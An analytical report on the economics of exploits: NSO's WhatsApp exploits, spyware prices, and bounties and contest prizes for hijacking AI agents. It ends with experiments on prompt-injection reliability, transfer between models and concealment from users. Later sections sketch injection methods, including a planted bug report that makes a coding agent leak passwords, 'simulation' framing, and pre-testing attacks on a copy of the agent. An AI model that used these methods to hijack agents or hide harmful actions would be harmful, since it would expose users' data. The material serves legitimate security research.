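| Eden | About February 2019 | WhatsApp changes in May 2019 |
| Erised | Late 2019 | Further changes, some time after May 2020 |

Of NSO's WhatsApp exploits, Heaven lasted about eight months at most, Eden about three, and Erised at least six. These lifetimes are far shorter than the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated for the exploits they studied. NSO's customers used these exploits heavily, which gave WhatsApp more chances to notice them, and WhatsApp could change its servers at any time. In December 2018 an NSO employee complained to colleagues that a server change had made every installation fail. NSO had a replacement about two months later. It was still using Erised after WhatsApp sued.

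A customer might not have known which of the three exploits it was using. NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that Pegasus chose the exploit automatically, and that customers wanted the intelligence and did not care how they got it. In WhatsApp's account of the evidence, the customer entered a phone number and pressed a button to install the spyware, and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. NSO disputes the conclusion WhatsApp drew from this and maintains that only its clients operate Pegasus.

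Those clients paid for access to a certain number of phones. An NSO executive testified that between 2018 and 2020 European governments paid a standard price of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, plus $1 million to $2 million to reach phones outside their country, TechCentral reported. Shohat said the full range was $3 million to about $30 million, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025), in *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. NSO executives also acknowledged that the product's value depended on zero-click delivery, according to Swift (2025), in *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware*.

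According to The Record, an expert witness calculated that NSO took in at least $31 million in 2019 from licences covering the WhatsApp exploits. That is about $22,000 for each of the 1,400 devices WhatsApp detected, within the range that i-Soon charged for a compromised email account. The comparison is rough because the revenue is a minimum and WhatsApp may have missed some devices. Still, it suggests that an ordinary police budget could cover the price per target of an exploit chain worth millions.

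This is possible because the vendor spreads the cost across its customers. By Ellis's figures, a chain costs $7 million and maintaining it costs $200,000 a month, so a government that bought and maintained one alone would spend $9.4 million in the first year. A vendor with ten customers could cover that by charging each $940,000, and an eleventh customer would add almost nothing to the vendor's costs.

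NSO's actual costs were much higher, because it needed many chains and a staff to keep replacing them. It spent $52 million on research and development in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. In total, it spent around $10 million a month, mostly on salaries. At the old standard price of $7 million a year, nine customers would cover the 2024 research bill, and 18 would cover all its spending. NSO apparently had too few customers or could not charge them enough, since Shohat said it lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Customers also shared the same exploits, so when WhatsApp blocked one, everyone who relied on it lost that way in on the same day.

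### How much of the trade is visible

Investigators can count exploits only after someone has caught them in use. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which shows a large and fairly steady business. On phones, they counted 17 in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The 2025 rise in phone zero-days came partly from longer exploit chains and partly from investigators recovering more complete chains.

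The finding that spyware vendors had overtaken state espionage groups rests on a narrow margin. Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. It firmly assigned 15 to surveillance vendors and 12 to states, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* puts the vendors' total at 18 when likely cases are included. With 48 cases unattributed, the true order could easily be the reverse. Charrier and colleagues also describe several years of growth in the vendors' share, even as the vendors took more care to avoid discovery, and that trend is better evidence than the lead in a single year.

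### Attempts to shrink the market

Apple's main technical defense is memory integrity enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025. The phone's chip attaches a hidden tag to each block of memory and stops a program that tries to use a block with the wrong tag. The protection targets memory errors like the one FORCEDENTRY exploited. Apple promised a thousand of the new phones to civil society groups for people at risk from spyware, according to a passage quoted by a reader of *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

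Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted across all products in 2025, so even a complete defence against them would leave attackers other options. Attackers also target poorly defended software. Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit for Samsung phones that used a single flaw in an image-reading component to reach all the photos and videos on the device. The component wasn't isolated the way better-protected software is, and it lacked several standard defences. A buyer who mostly wants photos doesn't need a long chain of exploits against the best-defended part of the phone, which limits how much hardening one part can raise prices.

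Attacks on iPhones have continued despite the new protection. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) reports infections through iMessage in December 2025 and January 2026. In September 2026 Apple fixed another zero-day in its image-drawing software, which Meta's security team had reported, and warned of an extremely sophisticated attack, according to Kovacs's *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (2026). Neither case proves that the memory protection failed, because many people still carry older iPhones that lack it. As those phones go out of use over the next few years, it should become clearer whether vendors can defeat the protection at a price their customers will pay.

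Apple also competes with brokers for researchers. In October 2025 it doubled its top bounty to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to those of spyware vendors, and bonuses can more than double that, Schneier on Security reported. The basic award is between 29% and 40% of Crowdfense's iPhone price, but brokers pay in stages, which narrows the gap. Williams's last contract paid 60% up front. On those terms, a $5 million sale would bring $3 million at first and the rest only if the exploit kept working. That is still more than Apple's basic award, but a researcher who values certainty or wants to publish the work might choose Apple.

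A bounty of this size probably raises the price of the exploits that remain for sale, since brokers have to outbid it. It can shrink the market only by reducing supply, because it doesn't reduce governments' demand for exploits or their budgets. Once Apple buys an exploit chain and fixes the flaws it relies on, brokers can no longer sell that chain, and the fix may also disable a chain someone else holds.

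The US government has used sanctions against exploit dealers. On 24 February 2026, the day a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, it sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and several associates. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets. The government also sanctioned Advance Security Solutions, which appears to be the startup that had offered $20 million six months earlier, because OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, lists its other name as "Advanced Security Solutions" and gives an address in Dubai.

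Sanctions make it harder to pay sellers and riskier to deal with a broker, but dealers can move. The State Department said Zelenyuk had set up a company in the Emirates, probably in part to get around existing restrictions on Russian bank accounts. Intellexa, a spyware vendor the US had already sanctioned, was still exploiting zero-days at the end of 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025). NSO, on a US trade blacklist since 2021, was losing money by 2023 but kept developing exploits. The blacklist may have contributed to those losses, though NSO was also paying for a long lawsuit.

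In May 2025 the jury in the lawsuit awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in ordinary damages and $167.25 million in punitive damages against NSO (Villegas Bravo, 2025). The judge cut the punitive award to about $4 million that October but also barred NSO from attacking WhatsApp again. A vendor whose customers pay for whichever exploit works can withstand losing one route into phones if others stay open.

Diplomats have asked less of the trade. Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024, and its 2025 code of practice is voluntary. Under the code, governments may have lawful reasons to use commercial hacking tools, but they should buy and use them responsibly. A government that follows the code might avoid a vendor with a record of abuse but would still buy from others, so the code is more likely to redirect spending than to reduce it.

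These measures seem to have raised costs for vendors and risks for brokers without driving away buyers. Higher prices could still reduce sales, and a government that can no longer afford a zero-click chain may settle for something cheaper. Public counts of vulnerabilities can't show whether sales have fallen, because they include only the vulnerabilities that investigators found, and a single vulnerability may be used by one customer or twenty.

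### The conditions that made it possible

Two operating systems run nearly all the world's smartphones, and most smartphone owners use one of a few messaging apps. Brokers pay the most for exploits for these products because a single exploit can reach so many of the people a government might want to watch. NSO's customers used one flaw in WhatsApp to attack hundreds of targets in 51 countries, according to CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack*. If those people had used dozens of unrelated apps, NSO would have needed an exploit for each app, and fewer customers would have shared the cost of each exploit.

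The buyers were also mostly acting within the law of their own countries, so sellers had a steady income and could go to court over stolen exploits, which a criminal gang could not do. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells tools for opening seized phones, has more than 6,000 public and private customers in 100 countries. In July 2026 it sued a former contractor and a Spanish rival in a US federal court, accusing them of taking secrets about an unknown flaw in iPhone chips, according to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026). American prosecutors also treated Trenchant's exploits as property when they charged Williams with stealing trade secrets.

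The market's high prices came from customers with few targets. Governments usually knew whom they wanted to spy on, and a customer who will pay $7 million to watch 15 phones at a time can use an exploit sparingly and so keep it hidden. A criminal who needs thousands of victims will soon expose it. The two groups are becoming less distinct, however. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) describes criminals using government-grade spyware against ordinary iPhone owners, and a security report that attributes most of its detections to criminals.

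Each exploit had to stay secret long enough to earn back its cost. In June 2026, the Spanish company published research on the chip flaw. This drew Apple's attention to the flaw and, Magnet argues in its complaint, sharply reduced the value of Magnet's tool, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*. NSO's experience with WhatsApp suggests that months of secrecy, rather than years, can be enough if a vendor has the staff to build a replacement and sells its customers access by the year.

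The market also benefited because phone makers can see very little of what happens on a phone after they sell it. Apple learned of FORCEDENTRY only because an activist let outside researchers examine a phone and its backup. State espionage groups have turned to routers and security appliances partly because most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders. WhatsApp could see more, because attacks on its users had to cross its own network. Heaven had relied on a relay server run by NSO, but Eden had to pass through WhatsApp's. Courthouse News reported that in May 2019, about three months after NSO created Eden, an intern at WhatsApp noticed messages on the company's servers with strange data in fields that users can't edit. WhatsApp shut the exploit down that month.

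## What is paid for agent exploits today

The best-documented prices for hijacking an AI agent come from buyers who want the flaw fixed. Mozilla, the AI companies and the organiser of a hacking contest offer up to $40,000 for an attack on an agent, while brokers have advertised millions for an attack on a phone. This comparison may make agent exploits look less valuable than they are, because brokers pay for the flaw to stay secret. Still, the bounty terms show which attacks defenders value, and researchers' response shows how readily they supply those attacks at these prices.

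### 0DIN

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a programme that buys flaws in other companies' AI products. 0DIN started in June 2024 with *jailbreaks*, prompts that a user writes to make a model break its safety rules. In March 2026 it also began buying attacks on agents (Eddings, *0DIN Expands*, 2026).

The price depends on what the attacker can make the agent do. As of April 2026, 0DIN paid $1,000 to $5,000 for reading data without permission, $2,500 to $7,500 for changing or deleting data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands or code, according to its *Program Scope*. The apps it covered included the coding agent Cursor, Microsoft's Copilot, and the AI web browsers Atlas (from OpenAI) and Comet (from Perplexity).

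0DIN also grades attacks by how they reach the victim. A zero-click attack gets the highest grade and takes effect when the agent processes a document, an email attachment or some other source. A "passive trigger" attack ranks in the middle and needs the victim to do something routine, such as opening a file. "Active deception" ranks lowest because the attacker has to persuade the victim to take a particular step. 0DIN pays nothing if the victim would have to paste the attacker's prompt into the agent.

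Eddings describes a bug report with hidden instructions that make a coding agent leak a project's stored passwords when it reviews the report. Someone may well have asked the agent for that review, so "zero-click" here means the victim does nothing beyond using the agent normally. EchoLeak was zero-click in the same sense.

The best-paid submissions combine zero-click delivery with serious damage across several companies' products. 0DIN's scoring of jailbreaks explains its interest in breadth. The score is

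S = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

where V and M are the shares of vendors and models that the jailbreak works on, R measures how well it adapts to other forbidden subjects, and F measures the quality of the output. Breadth of one kind or another therefore makes up 70% of the score. Eddings argues that a jailbreak limited to one subject probably exploits a quirk of training that the maker will soon remove, whereas a broad one reflects a weakness that is harder to repair. 0DIN does not use this formula for agents. If the same pattern holds for them, though, the broadest techniques would also last longest, and a spyware vendor would value them for that reason.

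Unlike a broker, 0DIN coordinates disclosure with the product's maker after a purchase and offers defenders a threat feed, a stream of information about attacks to look out for. A fix would make a broker's exploit useless, but it doesn't end 0DIN's business. 0DIN also has no reason to pay for long exclusive use.

### The AI companies' own bounties

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for harms that its ordinary security programme does not cover. These include attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. OpenAI (2026) requires the attack to work at least half the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear steps for reducing them. OpenAI pays up to $100,000, about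 13 times as much, for critical conventional flaws in its products and infrastructure, according to Naraine's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

A 50% success rate is low for a phone exploit, and a spy who could safely send only one message would have an even chance of failing. But a criminal sending thousands of emails might profit from an injection that works one time in twenty, which would be too unreliable for OpenAI's programme to pay for.

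Google set up a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data, SecurityWeek reported. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Like 0DIN, Google pays more for attacks that change data than for those that read it. Governments that buy spyware mostly want to read data, so they may pay most for different attacks than defenders do.

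Microsoft's terms of November 2024 offered $4,000 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot. Microsoft reserved the maximum for critical flaws with high-quality reports and offered $12,000 for equally serious flaws with poor reports. The terms did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak, though Microsoft said it might consider flaws in related services under a separate programme.

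Anthropic's bounty policy covers its systems and user data, and it pays only for reports detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the problem. In 2025 Anthropic also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The safeguards in that test were meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacker in such a case is the user, so the offer is not evidence of the price of hijacking someone else's agent.

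The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that all three companies paid researchers for agent hijacks and then kept quiet about the flaws. Public advisories therefore understate how many of these attacks researchers have sold to defenders.

The eligibility rules favour problems that a company can fix. For harms outside its listed categories, OpenAI will consider a reward if the report points to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Microsoft warned in its terms that it might not pay for types of vulnerability it was already developing broad defences against. A technique that works because models cannot reliably separate instructions from data is hard to fix with discrete repairs, and the company probably already knows about the general problem. The company may therefore offer little for a technique that an attacker could use against many people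 for a long time. If brokers ever outbid the AI companies by a wide margin, it could well be for such techniques.

### Pwn2Own in Berlin

Bounty programmes are hard to compare because they cover different products, reward different results and have different budgets. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, avoids some of these problems because one organiser, the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, sets the prizes for many products. Contestants attack up-to-date products on stage, and the Zero Day Initiative reports the flaws to the makers, who have 90 days to prepare a fix before it publishes the details. It also uses the flaws to protect Trend Micro's customers, on average 115 days ahead of the rest of the industry, Gibson reported in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026). Early knowledge of a flaw is therefore worth money to defenders too, even when they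 tell the maker at once.

For the Berlin contest of May 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed prizes for attacks on three coding agents: $40,000 for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and $30,000 for Cursor. A partial attack on the Firefox browser was worth $50,000, and one on Microsoft's SharePoint server $100,000. The top prizes of $200,000 were for Microsoft's Exchange mail server and VMware ESXi, a *hypervisor* (software that runs many virtual computers on one machine). An attack that gives greater privileges to someone already on a Windows 11 computer was worth $30,000, the same as an attack on Cursor.

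Some of the difference reflects the work involved. Compass Security won $40,000 with a single flaw in how Codex handled special characters, Childs reported, whereas the winning attack on Exchange chained three vulnerabilities. But the number of flaws doesn't explain the whole difference, because the $200,000 attack on ESXi needed only one memory error, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). The ESXi prize also required the attacker to cross from one customer's virtual machine into another's, which would be disastrous for a company that rents out virtual machines.

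Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) counts eleven entries that targeted coding agents: five against Codex, four against Claude Code and two against Cursor. At least four of the eleven were *collisions*, in which the attack worked but used a flaw that someone had already reported. Three of these involved Claude Code. Anthropic already knew of the flaw behind the first, and the two on the last day used flaws that other researchers had disclosed to the Zero Day Initiative. Collisions earn smaller prizes. On the first day, a collision against Claude Code earned $20,000 and one against Codex earned $10,000.

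Most of the Codex entries counted as new, but Trend Micro describes the flaws as similar and the general idea behind them as already known. It says the problems in all three products arise because coding agents rely on older developer tools with powers that become dangerous when an agent uses them, and because the agents ask users to approve risks users may not be able to judge.

Four of the eleven entries were collisions, or 36%, while Herr and colleagues found that 12.7% of reports in ordinary software were duplicates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a contest sends many skilled people after the same few products at once. Still, anyone who had stored one of these flaws in early 2026 would have had a good chance of losing it that May.

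The contest also ran out of slots for the first time in its 19 years, and the organiser closed registration on 7 May. Hackread reports that some of the rejected researchers published their findings in revenge. It is unclear how many of those findings concerned agents. These researchers gave away work they might have tried to sell, but people who apply to Pwn2Own have already decided to disclose what they found, so their choice is weak evidence that no broker was interested.

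### Pwn2Own in Ireland

The Zero Day Initiative limited its October contest in Cork to 80 entries. Most entrants had to have already earned at least $15,000 from the initiative, but up to ten places were open to newcomers. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) also sets out the rules for coding agents. The attack had to arrive through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, while the agent was doing a common task. Jailbreaks counted only if they crossed a security boundary, and attacks on agents with permission checks turned off did not count. An attacker targeting a stranger's agent would face similar conditions.

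The prize for Codex was still $40,000. The schedule *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) lists the same prize for a Philips hub that controls household lights, and $50,000 for a Sonos speaker. *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ikotas Labs, a Japanese team, broke into Codex with one argument injection flaw. In this type of flaw, a program passes an attacker's text to a second program, which treats the text as an option that changes its behavior.

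The phone prizes varied much more. A remote attack on Google's Pixel 10 was worth up to $300,000, and one on Samsung's Galaxy S26 was worth $50,000. The number of users cannot explain the gap, because Samsung sells far more phones than Google, but difficulty probably does. Contestants broke into the Galaxy six times in the first two days (Antipov, *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*, 2026). Nobody broke into the Pixel until the last day, when Ikotas Labs chained several flaws and won the full prize. Two other teams earned $150,000 and $112,500 for attacks on the same phone. The three Pixel prizes came to about $560,000 (Kovacs, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, 2026), or about 45% of the $1.262 million that the contest paid out for 98 zero-days.

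Nobody entered an attack on the iPhone 17, although it also carried a prize of up to $300,000. Apple and the brokers offer millions, so a researcher with a working iPhone exploit had little reason to bring it to Cork.

The contest's largest prize has been offered for attacks on messaging apps. In 2025 a researcher registered to demonstrate a zero-click attack on WhatsApp for $1 million but withdrew because the attack was not ready for public presentation, according to Paganini's *Summoning Team won Master of Pwn as Pwn2Own Ireland Rewards $1,024,750*. That prize was 25 times the later one for Codex. The Zero Day Initiative brought the messaging category back in 2026, and Childs noted that more than three billion people use WhatsApp.

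### The prices side by side

| Date of terms | Target | Required result | Highest reward | Who receives the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Consumer versions of Microsoft Copilot | Critical flaw | $30,000 | Microsoft |
| 2025 | OpenAI products and infrastructure | Critical conventional flaw | $100,000 | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Google's flagship AI products | Altering a victim's account or data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Google |
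| October 2025 | Google's flagship AI products | Stealing sensitive data | $15,000 before bonuses | Google |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Hijack that works at least half the time | $7,500 | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Other companies' AI apps | Reading data | $5,000 | 0DIN, then the maker |
| April 2026 | Other companies' AI apps | Changing data | $7,500 | 0DIN, then the maker |
| April 2026 | Other companies' AI apps | Running commands or code | $15,000 | 0DIN, then the maker |
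| May 2026 | Codex or Claude Code | Successful attack on stage | $40,000 | Zero Day Initiative, then the maker |
| May 2026 | Cursor | Successful attack on stage | $30,000 | Zero Day Initiative, then the maker |
| May 2026 | Exchange or ESXi | Successful attack on stage | $200,000 | Zero Day Initiative, then the maker |
| October 2026 | Codex | Attack through outside content | $40,000 | Zero Day Initiative, then the maker |
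| October 2026 | Pixel 10 | Remote attack | $300,000 | Zero Day Initiative, then the maker |

Companies revise these amounts, so the older rows may understate what they pay now, Microsoft's most of all.

OpenAI's safety bounty also covers Codex, so we can compare what two buyers pay for attacks on the same product. The contest prize is more than five times OpenAI's maximum for a hijack. Part of the gap comes from what the attacks achieve, because contestants generally aim to run their own code on the victim's machine, while OpenAI's figure also covers leaks. 0DIN pays three times as much for running code as for reading data, which suggests that what the attacks achieve explains much of the gap but not all of it.

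A flaw's classification can affect the payout even more. OpenAI's staff may move a report from the safety programme to the security programme, which pays up to $100,000. A researcher who gets Codex to run hostile code might earn very different sums depending on whether OpenAI attributes the flaw to the harness or the model. Defenders already pay for harness bugs much as they pay for other software bugs, but they pay less for prompt injections and attach more conditions.

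### Brokers and government suppliers

The first sign of a phone-like market would be a standing offer from a firm that supplies governments. None of the buyers in the table provides that sign, because they all tell the maker what they have bought. The brokers' public offers described earlier were for phones and other conventional software. It is unclear whether any broker has begun to buy agent exploits.

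Even an absence of advertisements would prove little, because a firm with its own researchers or a few trusted suppliers does not need to advertise. A broker could also buy an agent exploit without calling it one. Many software developers run Codex on their own computers, and a broker could list a flaw that lets an attacker run code there as a way into a developer's machine.

### Why the prices are low

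Abundant supply is the best-supported explanation for the prices of coding-agent exploits. Researchers in Berlin competed for coding-agent prizes of $30,000 and $40,000, and several brought flaws that others had already found. Nobody attacked the iPhone 17, despite a $300,000 prize. The Galaxy S26 also supports this explanation, since contestants broke it repeatedly and its prize was close to that for a coding agent.

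Language models probably add to the supply. All the contestants Trend Micro asked had used them in their work, and many had used coding agents to look for flaws, although they reported many false alarms. Muncaster cites Google figures showing that vulnerability disclosures across all software doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. He also cites research finding that attackers have exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities AI has discovered, so reliable exploits may still be scarce.

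The Zero Day Initiative could test whether exploits for coding agents are abundant by doubling the prize for them. If they are, the larger prize should bring more entries and more collisions. If it instead brings longer and more original exploit chains, the old prize was too low to pay for that work, and good exploits are scarcer than the Berlin results suggest.

Weak demand would also keep prices down. Apple has to compete with brokers for researchers, but OpenAI may not have to if spyware vendors are content to attack phones. Low prices alone can't show whether demand is weak or supply is abundant, but records of actual attacks could. If exploits are plentiful, attackers should be using many of them. If few attackers want them, investigators should find few cases, even in widely used agents with known weaknesses.

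The market is young. Google's AI programme started in October 2025, and OpenAI's bounty for hijacks and 0DIN's bounty for agents both started in March 2026. Low starting prices may not last, since Zerodium's iPhone price rose quickly in its early days. If prices are low mainly because the market is new, rewards for the same result against the same product should rise over the next few years as buyers learn what the access is worth. The Codex prize did not change between May and October 2026, but five months is too short to tell. Better defences also push prices up, so a rise alone would not confirm this explanation.

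Prices for exploits against products that change quickly may stay low even after the market matures. Trend Micro observes that Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer, is an unattractive contest target because it updates so often. A team can spend weeks on an exploit and then find that it fails on the latest version. Frequent updates therefore make exploits more expensive to supply and less valuable to buyers who want to store them.

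Limited bounty budgets explain low rewards for AI flaws least well at the largest companies. Google could afford to pay more for these flaws but has chosen to spend the money elsewhere. It paid researchers a record $17.1 million in 2025 and raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). The Android reward is 50 times Google's maximum for an attack on an AI product. SecurityWeek reported that a full exploit chain against Chrome can still earn $250,000, even though Google has cut other Chrome rewards.

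Budgets matter more to a contest. Three coding-agent prizes of $200,000 each would have used up nearly half of the $1,298,250 that Childs reports the Berlin event paid out. Reviewers' time is also limited. Google paused its open-source bounty in October 2026 because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). A higher reward might attract even more such reports. Programmes could help settle the question by publishing how often they pay their maximum. A programme that pays its maximum every month and still turns good reports away is short of money or staff. If it has never paid the maximum, it is more likely to be short of good attacks.

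Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, which researchers can install and take apart on their own computers. Pwn2Own has no category for assistants that read a company's mail and files, which an intelligence service would probably most like to control. The only public prices for exploits against these assistants come from their makers and from 0DIN, who buy them to get the flaws fixed. A leaked contract or a court record like the one in the Williams case would be much better evidence of what someone who intends to use a working hijack would pay for it.

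## Experiments on how long hijacking techniques stay usable

Bounties are a poor guide to what a spy would pay for a working hijack, but experiments can show how useful one would be. A technique is worth stockpiling only if it works reliably, works on many targets and keeps working after updates. Researchers have measured reliability in detail and have fairly good evidence on how widely techniques work. They have barely studied whether techniques keep working after updates, although this matters most to anyone building a stockpile.

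### One attempt and many

AI companies publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Gray Swan, a security company, tested the model with 1,804 attacks people had written for its public contests. It chose attacks that had carried over well from one model to another. The attacks covered 37 scenarios in which an agent wrote code, used other software tools or operated a computer through its screen. For this test, Anthropic left out its defences aimed specifically at prompt injection.

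An attacker had a 0.1% chance of hijacking Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. The tool-use result is relevant to espionage because an assistant that searches a company's mail usually does so through tools. Other companies' models were easier to hijack. The most resistant, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was hijacked 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the others between 24% and 53% of the time.

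The model behind these figures had a successor by November, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

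1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. But if victims noticed only 1% of attempts, they would have about a 40% chance of noticing at least one of the 50.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares measured success rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 (from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and Opus 4.6 (from VentureBeat) are now historical. The tests differed, so the table can't rank the models.

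| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets are much harder than others. If 4% of attempts succeed in half of all scenarios and none succeed in the other half, the average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is only about 44%. More attempts cannot raise that chance above 50%.

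Average success rates also don't show what a buyer most wants to know, which is whether any single attack works reliably. Fable 5.1's rate comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the measured one to a little over twice as high. One or two excellent attacks could have produced all five successes, or five mediocre ones could each have succeeded once by luck. A spy needs only one attack, and would gladly pay for one that worked two times in three even if the other 1,803 never worked.

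Companies' figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed different things and used different tests. Results also depend on how an attack arrives. GPT-5.6 was good at resisting injections typed into a chat but worse at resisting those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Someone hijacking a stranger's agent would have to use outside content.

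### Repeating an attack and hiding it

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the contest that NIST summarised, with more detail on individual attacks. Each participant saw an agent's conversation up to a certain point and wrote text for one place that an outsider could control, such as an email or a web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its answer to the user gave no sign of it.

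Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

Many attempts failed because the model's answer did not conceal the hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the secrecy test in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and its answer passed in only about 24% of those cases, so most hijacks of Opus 4.5 could have alerted the user.

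Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten. Many failed. At least half worked again on Claude and GPT models, about the same rate as on weaker models. Some drop was inevitable, because an attack that works one time in ten still counted as successful if it had worked once. A success rate of around 50% would just meet OpenAI's bounty rule.

A spy could improve those odds by first making fifty attempts on their own copy of the agent, where the victim can't notice, and then sending only the best message to the target. The success rate of the best message therefore matters more than the average across many messages. However, the provider may see the tests on its servers, and the copy must resemble the victim's agent, with the same model and similar tools and permissions.

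### Attacks that work on many models

Gray Swan has run large contests since early 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April that year. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models by chatting with the agents and by planting instructions in data the agents would read. Claude models were the most resistant. Gray Swan's later contests have concentrated on planted instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists one at the end of 2025 and five more by August 2026.

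The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed provides the best evidence on how widely attacks work across models. They ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 contest models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas weak models are also vulnerable to simpler tricks that fail on stronger ones.

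If that pattern holds for newer models, the best attack to own is one that works on the best-defended model, since it will probably work on many others too. A buyer who doesn't know which model a target's assistant uses would value that breadth. That breadth would also make attacks on well-defended models more expensive than other attacks, as happens with phones. But 44 attacks are a small sample, and participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which makes attacks look more portable than they are.

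One family of attack texts, which differed from each other by only a few words, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The texts presented the agent's situation as a simulation that the attacker controlled. One participant wrote all 63 successful attacks in this family, and three of the next four broadest families also had a single author each. Anyone can copy these texts, but few people in the contest came up with one, so a buyer who wanted more of them might do better to hire the writer than to buy an existing one.

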